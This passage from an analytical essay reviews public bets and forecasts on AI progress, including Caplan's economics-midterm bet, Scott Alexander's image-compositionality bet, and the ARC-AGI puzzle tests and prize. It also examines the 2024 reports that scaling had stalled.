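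- He estimated that about 80% of MATH problems needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition.
- The test cases in APPS were weak enough for incorrect programs to pass.
- A gold medal at the Olympiad was probably easier than he had assumed.
- Most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so the Tesla threshold was lower than he had intended.

He still thought that they had been right about the robot.

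Barnett explained his mistake in a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He wrote that his timelines had been too long, and that he had not realised past trends implied he would lose "unless progress slows down by a lot". He and Besiroglu had therefore made a stall claim without noticing. They had picked thresholds that sounded distant, but extrapolating existing trends would have shown that several were only a few years away.

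Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Both paid. Barnett had not yet lost under the terms when he conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects, and he was sceptical that OpenAI would spend $1 billion on training one model very soon. He conceded because he expected to lose and thought that any win would come from a technicality and be uninteresting.

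An early concession is risky because it rests on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, someone who was right is recorded as having lost. One of the winners therefore reserved the right to return the money if progress was slow. But Barnett's concession also gave readers his analysis almost three years before the deadline, while they could still use it, and removed the temptation to argue over wording.

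One reader thought Barnett should now accept the original post's forecast of danger within three to seven years. Barnett answered that it depended on which event was meant. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had already made this distinction when the bet began, writing that there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a large effect on the economy.

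### The seven milestones by December 2026

At least two milestones had occurred by the first deadline, 1 January 2026, which was enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems, which were new. Reasoning models had also passed 90% on MATH.

The losing side could have disputed the MATH result. The terms excluded models that had seen test questions in training, and in 2024 a reader of the bet cited a study as significant evidence that this had happened. The study tested models on MATH problems rewritten so that the numbers could be changed, and the models did much worse on the new versions. Such a drop can come from memorised answers or from fragile reasoning. The objection would have been fair, but it probably would not have changed the outcome of the bet, because the cost of the largest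 training runs has very likely passed $1 billion at cloud prices. Companies rarely publish these costs, so this milestone depends on outside estimates.

The MMLU and APPS milestones are harder to settle, although current models are far stronger than those the forecasters had in mind. The best models average above 90% on MMLU, but some subjects, notably virology, have so many errors in their answer keys that even an expert might not reach 80%. Developers largely moved from APPS to newer programming tests before anyone had a reason to check the threshold. Both forecasts included a benchmark and a number, but no rule for what to do if the benchmark was faulty or fell out of use.

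Neither physical milestone appears to have been met. Companies have shown robots handling dishes, but the terms require measurements showing near-human speed and errors in fewer than 1% of tests. Tesla publishes collision figures, while the bet counts every serious mistake that a human driver had to correct, so the software may have met the standard without anyone outside Tesla being able to show it. Barnett's confidence about the robot has held up well so far.

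### Caplan's midterm

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on fast progress. His opponent was Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan had made more than 20 public bets and had not lost any, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024).

Friends had told Caplan that AI could already beat most economics students. He predicted that ChatGPT would get a C− on his latest labour economics midterm, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without much understanding. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, on his blog, Bet On It, he reported that it had done worse, scoring 31 out of 100.

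In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalled being surprised that this result had not impressed Caplan. Ten years earlier, computers could rarely give a coherent answer to an exam question, let alone a correct one. Caplan was judging AI by the level it had reached, while Barnett was judging it by how fast it was improving. A bet on AI's performance at a later date would show which was the better guide.

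Caplan (2023) set out the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, and otherwise loses the $500 he paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, another economist, who can replace the exam with an earlier one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

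Caplan argued from a base rate. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold and deliver far too little, and he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. A commenter replied that this rule will be right most of the time but will miss every technology that does transform the world. The rule also leaves out evidence about the particular technology, such as the pace of improvement that Barnett had pointed to.

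GPT-4 came out two months later. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. An A required 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an even mix means a 50% chance of an A on each exam, independently, the chance of five or more As out of six is 7/64, or 11%, so Caplan would have been about 89% sure of winning. After GPT-4, he put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

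Barnett had graded a separate set of GPT-4's answers to the midterm and given them 66. On a question about student loans, GPT-4 answered "true" in Barnett's test and got full marks, but "false" in Caplan's and got four out of ten. This variation matters because the AI gets only one attempt per exam. Even a model with an 80% chance of an A each time would win the bet only about 66% of the time. Barnett was reasonable to say he wasn't yet sure GPT-4 could win the bet.

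Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post, which included the exam and his suggested answers. Friends assured him that it had not, but he also tested it on an exam for a new course. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. This was a much better check than rerunning a published exam, and it removed most of the doubt about leaked answers.

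The grading is still a weakness, because Caplan knew which answers came from GPT-4 and had money at stake. Some readers also complained that he took off marks for disagreeing with his politics. For example, he marked GPT-4 down for not saying that the purpose of a basic-income experiment is to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. But these problems should have made a high score less likely, so they don't undermine the result.

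Caplan admitted that he had been wrong but did not concede the bet. He wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, and called GPT-4 the exception to his rule about new technologies. His response differed from Barnett's and was also fair, because he changed his stated probability in public and kept to a contract that still gave him some chance of winning. If he loses, his earlier estimate of about an 89% chance of winning would have a Brier score of 0.79, and his later estimate of 12.5% would score about 0.02.

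As of December 2026, neither man appears to have announced a settlement, and the deadline is still more than two years away. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was at one point January 2025, perhaps because forecasters expected him to concede early. Current models would very probably win, but the bet requires six graded midterms, so general progress in AI can't settle it.

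### Landsburg's exam

Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, got a very different result in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023). He gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 nine questions from recent final exams in a second-year course and marked each answer out of ten. ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90, and GPT-4 scored 4.

His questions are not technically hard, but the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears. Both fruits sell for the same price, and the buyer likes them equally. Which should the buyer choose to benefit society? GPT-4 chose the pear on the grounds that competitive markets are efficient. But a monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple, while the price of a pear equals the cost of producing one more pear. Since the prices are the same, producing another apple uses fewer resources,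 so the buyer should choose the apple.

Another question has 100 identical people queuing for raspberries at a controlled price. The government gives each of them a coffee that costs $1 and that they value at 75 cents. GPT-4 subtracted the total value from the total cost and answered that society loses $25. The correct answer is $100, because free coffee attracts more people to the queue until the extra waiting cancels out the benefit of the coffee.

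Landsburg marked strictly, and his own answers contained mistakes. In a question about a town whose grocery shops merge into a monopoly, he calculated that four families would leave. He later corrected the monopoly price to $7.50. At that price, each family loses about $45 a month, more than the highest rent anyone would pay to live there, so all 20 families would leave. He had also left out a condition that his students were given. GPT-4's answer was still wrong, since it set the monopoly price equal to the cost of production and then stated that there was too little information. But Landsburg's mistakes show why a bet on an exam needs an appeal procedure like the one Caplan and Barnett agreed on.

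GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on Caplan's midterm, up from ChatGPT's 31, but only 4 out of 90 on Landsburg's exam, up from 0. A writer in April 2023 could therefore have used undergraduate economics to show either rapid progress or almost none. The two exams differ in construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Two of Caplan's eight questions asked what a particular author had argued, and GPT-4 got full marks on both. Without them it would have scored 53 out of 80, or 66%, so recall doesn't explain its A. But Caplan gave many marks for a sound explanation of a standard idea, whereas Landsburg gave almost none unless the model identified why the standard answer failed.

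Landsburg concluded that his students could stop worrying about being overtaken by AI "anytime soon". This forecast had no date, and a single exam could not support it.

Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (March 2024) reported that Claude 3 Opus, a later model and one of the leading ones at the time, failed badly on some of the same questions. It got the fruit question wrong in the same way as GPT-4, although the post had swapped the apples and pears. After several rounds of leading questions, it worked out the correct answer and explained it clearly, but as the post noted, this is of little use to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

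That appears to be the most recent published result on Landsburg's questions, and it predates reasoning models, so it is very weak evidence about the models of 2026. Repeating the exam now wouldn't provide much evidence either, because Landsburg's questions and answers have been online since 2023 and may be in the training data. A fair test would need new questions of the same kind, as in Caplan's second midterm.

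## The bet on image prompts and its repeated judging, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022, Scott Alexander made a bet with a reader on whether AI could draw five short scenes correctly within three years. Judging the bet repeatedly caused trouble because pictures, unlike exams, don't come with a marking scheme.

The bet was about compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. An image model draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. To match the prompt, it has to include every object, give each the right properties and put them in the right relation to each other. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, new at the time, often failed to do this. Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI models, asked it for a red cat sitting on a blue dog, with a black pig flying overhead. DALL-E 2 never drew a blue dog, and in two of the pictures the cat sat on the pig.

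Alexander expected such problems to go away with a few months of research, and guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of them". Vitor, a commenter on his blog Astral Codex Ten, disagreed, and thought the errors showed that these systems had no internal model of the world, which was why they did well only with vague requests that many different answers could satisfy. Truly solving the problem seemed to Vitor "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI.

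### The terms

As Alexander set out in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the test would take place on 1 June 2025, with the best image model that either of them could get access to. Alexander would choose the model. The prompts asked for:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
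- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

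These terms required accuracy but very little reliability. Suppose a model gets each image right with probability q, independently. The chance of at least one correct image in ten is

1 − (1 − q)^10

which reaches 50% when q is about 6.7%. The chance of passing three or more of the five prompts is then also 50%. A model that drew 14 wrong pictures for every right one would therefore have had an even chance of winning.

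### Three years of judging

Alexander announced after three months that he had won the bet. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion no points, Google's PARTI two, and Google's Imagen three, which were for the cat, the llama and the farmer. He refused to count DALL-E 2's farmer, who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it, or a third prompt that PARTI got right only in its eleventh image. He was more lenient with Imagen, the model that would win him the bet. Imagen did not draw people, so he replaced them with robots in the prompts, and he accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer because the change had made the task harder. He later wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to the robots, which Vitor denies.

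Gary Marcus responded with *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), which opens with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 242* that Google had not tricked him, that he had sought someone to run his prompts, and that any fault was his own.

Surge AI then asked ten raters whether the Imagen pictures matched their prompts. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. Only five accepted the best llama, because some raters saw a globe instead of a bell or weren't sure it was attached to the animal. No rater thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge concluded that only the cat had clearly passed.

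The company also showed raters pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Hiding the prompts is a useful check because people who know what a picture should contain are more likely to see it there. It is also a harsher test than the bet, since people may not mention something that is plainly visible. When Surge had 20 raters compare the two models directly, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, whereas Alexander had scored Imagen three and DALL-E 2 zero.

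According to the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's page *Edwin Chen*, Alexander withdrew his claim and listed it among his blog's mistakes, adding "Sorry to Vitor and others". In a comment under the 2025 post, Vitor described waking up to hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over, and complained that Alexander had never apologised personally. The retraction partly answers that complaint, since its apology names Vitor. Vitor had a stronger complaint that Alexander announced the result without first asking whether Vitor agreed with his marking. The terms provided a judge for disagreements, but Alexander had not checked whether they disagreed.

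Edwin Chen, who ran Surge, returned to the bet because a forecasting contest on Alexander's blog had asked whether a model would win it by the end of 2023. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that five raters judged ten images per prompt from DALL-E 3 and ten from Midjourney. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. DALL-E 3 passed the cat prompt with nine correct images and the farmer prompt with two, which left it one prompt short of winning the bet.

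Two of the fox images were nearly correct. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but people who had not seen the prompt took the red shape at its mouth for a cherry or a tongue. Of DALL-E 3's 50 images, 11 (22%) were correct. That is well above the 6.7% that would have given a model equally accurate on every prompt an even chance of passing, but nine of the 11 were images of the cat.

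Forecasters had expected a win. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters, and Alexander reports 62% among prediction market users. The question resolved "no", so these forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. These forecasters overestimated AI, unlike those for the MATH benchmark, who had underestimated it. But they also had to predict how strictly the images would be judged, because the Metaculus question required a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Chen's company had already rejected basketballs for being too orange, so forecasters had reason to expect strict marking.

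In December 2024, images from Google's Imagen 3 appeared online, and Alexander later scored them three out of five. That score would have been enough to win the bet, but this time he did not declare victory. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation, got no answer and let the bet run to its deadline.

On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, by Alexander's marking. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers disputed details, but Alexander needed only three scenes and would have won without counting the basketball and stained-glass ones. Vitor conceded. A model that succeeded half the time would get all five right on the first try only about once in 32 attempts, so 4o was probably far more reliable on these prompts than the bet required.

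| Images | Judge | Prompts passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Alexander | None | 0 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | Cat, llama, farmer | 3 |
| The same Imagen images | Surge AI | Cat; raters split on the llama | 1 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI | Cat, farmer | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | Cat, llama, farmer | 3 |
| ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | All | 5 |

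Alexander and Surge scored the same Imagen pictures two points apart, while Surge's own scores rose by only one point over 16 months of progress. Using an outside judge was better than letting a bettor judge his own bet, particularly since Surge expected Alexander to win eventually and still ruled against him twice. But the terms didn't specify how many raters had to approve an image, so there was no rule for deciding the result when the raters split evenly on the llama.

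### The raven and the key

The raven prompt failed in every test before 2025. A judge has at least seven things to check: the stained-glass style, the woman, the library, the raven, its place on her shoulder, the key, and the key's place in the raven's mouth.

DALL-E 2 sometimes drew stained glass as a window in the library instead of using it as the style of the picture. It also drew a creature that was half woman and half raven. In the prompt for Imagen, a robot replaced the woman. Imagen got the style and the library right, but it put the bird on the robot's head and drew the robot holding something that raters described as a cane or an umbrella. The replacement also created a new way to fail, because the prompt still said "her" and the raters saw a male robot.

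Everyone agreed that both models had failed, but the raters disagreed about which had come closer. One rated Imagen much better because it showed the library. Another rated DALL-E 2 much better because its keys looked like keys and its ravens were complete, even though its robots had turned into ravens. They saw the same faults but weighed them differently. The bet required every detail to be correct, so judging it didn't require settling such disputes.

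DALL-E 3 never put the key in the raven's mouth in ten attempts. Alexander failed Imagen 3's version because it wasn't stained glass, a fault of style that is little evidence of whether the model could represent who was holding what. He and Gwern then passed 4o's version. One reader objected that the dark lines between the pieces of glass often didn't join up, as the metal strips in a real window must. It was unclear whether "correct in every particular" required a window that a glazier could build.

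### What the bet established

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but objected to his describing the bet as a test of whether AI would "master image compositionality", because success on a few prompts does not show general mastery. Marcus asked 4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

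Marcus also suspected that developers had trained on the five prompts, which had been public since 2022. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that it was easy to show 4o succeeding on other prompts of similar difficulty. One of his readers had proposed a diver in the sea holding a rabbit that wears eyeshadow, and 4o drew it to that reader's satisfaction. Marcus himself reported that 4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee. These are only a few informal tests, but they make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the win. Marcus argued that the model did worse on prompts nobody had discussed. But the prompt of his that 4o failed was also much harder than the original five, so it's unclear whether novelty or difficulty caused the errors.

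But he is right about mastery, and Alexander's own post contains evidence for it. Alexander asked 4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. The raven was almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to overcome the problem by planning a picture and drawing it in stages. He thinks such failures show that AI differs from people in degree, not in kind.

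The five prompts were therefore a limited test of compositionality in general. Each briefly described a scene with a few elements and one or two unlikely combinations, and some of the failures were about colour or artistic style. Surge AI raised this doubt in 2024 when it questioned how well the bet measured image understanding, though it still predicted that Alexander would win.

The bet showed that Alexander was right about scenes of that length. Vitor admitted to having been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and pointed out that he would have won if the deadline had been two years. The record supports this, since the best score in January 2024 was two and nobody reported a pass until that September. Alexander was also wrong to expect success within a few months, as a clear success took almost three years. He acknowledged in 2025 that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models.

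The bet's wording left the cause of the improvement open. Alexander had presented Imagen's pictures as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough, but the bet allowed any kind of model. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, whereas in 4o the language model generates the image itself. Alexander could see this change as the better language model he had asked for, while a sceptic could see it as a new approach that was needed in addition to scaling. The result also cannot show whether 4o has a model of the world, because Alexander and Vitor never agreed on what a correct picture would imply about that.

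Marcus offered Alexander another bet and predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The prediction has a date but no threshold for "easy", and a tester can always write a longer prompt. A reader of Alexander's post suggested a better design. The bettors would agree on ten prompts of equal difficulty, and a computer would pick five to publish so that people could follow the models' progress. The judge would keep the other five secret and use only those to decide the bet.

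## Claims of stalled progress from 2024 to 2026, with and without a test

François Chollet, whose remark about diminishing returns opened Marcus's 2018 paper, claimed in June 2024 that AGI progress had stalled, and attached a test to the claim. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. Its website carried the banner "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." Later that year, press reports said that larger models were bringing smaller gains, but nobody attached a test to those claims.

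### A puzzle test with a prize

Chollet had published the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each one shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. In one public puzzle, every blue cell gains orange neighbours above, below and on either side, every red cell gains yellow ones at its corners, and cells of other colours stay as they are. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%.

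By a stall, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) meant in *ARC Prize 2024* that larger models had become better at tasks resembling their training data, but their ability to handle new kinds of task had stayed roughly the same. The best program solved 20% of the ARC-AGI benchmark's private set in 2020 and 33% at the start of 2024. The claim was about one named ability and came with a measure and figures that anyone could check.

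Scores may also have been flat because few people were trying. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that most AI researchers barely knew the puzzles existed until the prize. Once a large prize was on offer, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% in five months, more than it had risen in the previous four years. Some of that gain came from new methods, but its speed suggests that neglect had contributed to the flat scores.

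To win the grand prize of $600,000, a team had to solve 85% of 100 private puzzles and publish its code. Its program could run for up to 12 hours on a single P100, a graphics chip from 2016, which cost about $10. The program had no internet access, so it couldn't use GPT-4 or any other commercial model. A separate leaderboard, with no prizes, allowed commercial models and up to $10,000 of computing on a different set of puzzles.

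In an update a day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) defended the limits, arguing that intelligence means learning new skills efficiently and that a program with unlimited computing power could try every possible rule. Knoop also admitted that the 85% threshold was "somewhat arbitrary" and corrected the launch material's claim that it was the average human score on the evaluation puzzles.

The 2024 contest had clear terms, so outsiders could forecast its result. Good Judgment's *Foxes ask* included a question on it, which resolved to the range from 40% to just under 55%. The winning team had scored 53.5%. MindsAI had scored 55.5% but couldn't win because it declined to publish its code. The answer therefore depended on the contest's publication rule as well as on the programs' scores.

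Because of the limits, an unclaimed prize was also weak evidence about the most capable models. A company could solve every puzzle with an expensive, secret model and the prize would remain unclaimed.

### OpenAI's o3 and the founders' response

In early December 2024, ARC Prize (2024) announced, "We believe AGI progress is no longer stalled." Knoop credited DeepMind's AlphaProof and OpenAI's o1, which he believed combined neural networks with a form of search. He called o1 the biggest leap in generalisation in a commercial model since 2019.

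The puzzle scores gave him little support at that point. A preview of o1 had solved 18% of the 100 puzzles in the set used for commercial models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional language model, had solved 14%. With so few puzzles, the standard error of that difference is about five points. Both models solved 21% of a set of 400 public puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 9% of the public set. If the stall ended in 2024, these scores suggest that it began to end with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in the same month as the prize.

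Much stronger evidence came on 20 December, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of o3, the successor to o1, had solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the $10,000 limit. It solved 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. By ARC Prize's later estimates, the two runs cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant to teach the format, but nobody outside the company had tested a version without that training, so its contribution is unknown.

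Whether o3 "passed" depends on which terms apply. It exceeded 85%, but only above the cost limit and on a different set of puzzles from the one used for the prize, and OpenAI kept the model private. The Manifold prediction market question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* applied roughly the same cost limit and resolved "no" for 1 January 2025, even though o3 had solved 91.5% of the public evaluation set in its costlier run.

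Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. He didn't think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also thought the result supported his original view, because GPT-3 had scored 0%, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o 5%, and he believed more of the same training would not have produced o3.

That is good evidence for the narrow claim that larger pretraining runs alone were not solving these puzzles, and it also supports Marcus's "pure scaling" reading of his own essay. It is weaker evidence for Chollet's next claim, that o3 "proves that architecture is everything". Chollet acknowledged that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked, and guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 at the time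 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and o3 as the result of more reinforcement learning.

Two months earlier, Knoop and Chollet (2024) had written in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning "is not enough to beat ARC Prize". If McAleese was right, this looks wrong as a claim about the puzzles, because o3 was a deep neural network that solved more than 85% of them when given enough time to reason. The statement was still literally true, since nobody had met the prize's terms.

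Knoop had made a bolder prediction in June. He wrote that the biggest problem for AI products was low user trust, caused by invented facts and inconsistent answers, and that a solution to ARC-AGI would, at a minimum, fix this. Models have since done very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and on a harder set, but they still make confident false statements. He could reply that nobody has found the cheap, open solution he had in mind, but most readers would have taken "a solution" to mean high accuracy on the puzzles.

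### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the original format but uses puzzles that need several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score below 30% on it, even with a lot of computing. The o3 that OpenAI eventually released, which differed from the preview, scored 3% at its medium setting. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post. At the high setting, o3 timed out or gave no response on most puzzles, so that setting was not fairly tested.

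ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that the player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. Reasoning between actions doesn't affect the score, but blindly trying every move lowers it.

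| Test | Date | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | Within the $10,000 limit | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | About 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | Medium setting | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | Contest limits | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Model alone | 31% |
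| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | With added software | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | As reported by ARC Prize | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | As reported at launch | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard setup | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard setup | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

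The figures for late 2025 come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gave Claude's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Scores depend heavily on the test conditions. A change of setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the gap between it and Claude on the standard setup. Software that the company Poetiq wrote to make Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers raised that model's score by 23 points and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

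Some of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 may also come from practice on similar puzzles. When the organisers tested a version of Gemini 3, the model referred to colours by the numbers used in ARC files, which the prompt had not mentioned. The organisers inferred that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. They also suspect that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on large numbers of similar puzzles. The private puzzles remain unseen, but they are no longer a new kind of problem for a model that has trained on a million similar ones.

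### Did the new tests move the goalposts?

The dates mostly rebut the possible criticism that Chollet and Knoop announced a harder test whenever models did well on the old one. Chollet had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, and the founders announced it, along with their reasons, about two weeks before the o3 result. At least one team had solved nearly half of the private puzzles in 2020 using brute-force search, so solving those puzzles was little evidence of intelligence. By the end of 2024, a combination of contest entries that used little compute could also solve 81% of the private set. Replacing a benchmark that close to saturation is good practice as long as the old result still counts. The founders did count it, since they publicly changed their minds about the stall.

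ARC Prize was less careful about what it inferred from the new test. In June 2025, it wrote that the "uniformly poor results" on ARC-AGI-2 strongly suggested that all reasoning models shared the same limitations, and that it could now say "very confidently" that AGI needed new ideas. But the designers had set out to make puzzles that were hard for AI, so early scores were bound to be low and couldn't show whether progress would be slow. By January 2026, ARC Prize's Chollet and Knoop judged that the remaining gap in accuracy on both puzzle sets was mainly an engineering problem, though they still thought that solving the puzzles cheaply would take new science.

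The time models took to do well on each test is better evidence. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for five years, until o3. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in about a year and a half, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% on the standard setup in eight months. Developers focus on these tests much more now than they did in 2019, so the comparison exaggerates the acceleration, but it is hard to reconcile with a stall.

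Changes to the test also caused problems for forecasters. The rules of Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* kept the threshold at 85% even if the organisers changed theirs, but didn't specify which version of the test counted. They named only Chollet's "abstraction and reasoning corpus", which soon had two versions of very different difficulty.

Chollet has a rule for when to stop making new tests. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This definition is fair, and under it he can't reject AGI forever because of old failures. But it is hard to score, because someone who fails to think of such a task may not have tried hard enough.

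### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought it was not reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks, such as coding. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations and that Google and Anthropic were having similar difficulties with their largest models.

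These reports were about pretraining. The Information also described OpenAI's plan to get further gains from reasoning, so it was not claiming that AI as a whole had stopped improving, though many people who repeated the story took it that way. Its story gave no score or date, but it named a model and a comparison, which is more than most stall claims include, and readers could check the claim when the model came out.

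The comparison was flawed because the two steps involved different increases in computing power. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, later put the increase from GPT-4 to Orion at about ten times. Under the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, 70 times the compute cuts the loss by about 19%, and ten times cuts it by 11%. Orion would therefore have improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 did on GPT-3, even if scaling had worked as before. To tell whether returns had worsened, a reporter would have needed OpenAI's predicted and measured losses for Orion, and the company published neither.

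Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, gave the story much of its authority. On 11 November, Reuters reported him as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He told the agency that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that researchers were now back in an "age of wonder and discovery". At the NeurIPS conference in December, he said that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to learn from.

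He made clear which meaning of "stalled" he intended, and an insider's view deserves some weight. But he didn't say which results had plateaued or when pretraining would end, so neither statement can be scored. He also changed his dates. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. By his earlier dates, scaling was already over when OpenAI trained GPT-3, while the later dates mean it was still going on when he told Reuters that it had ended.

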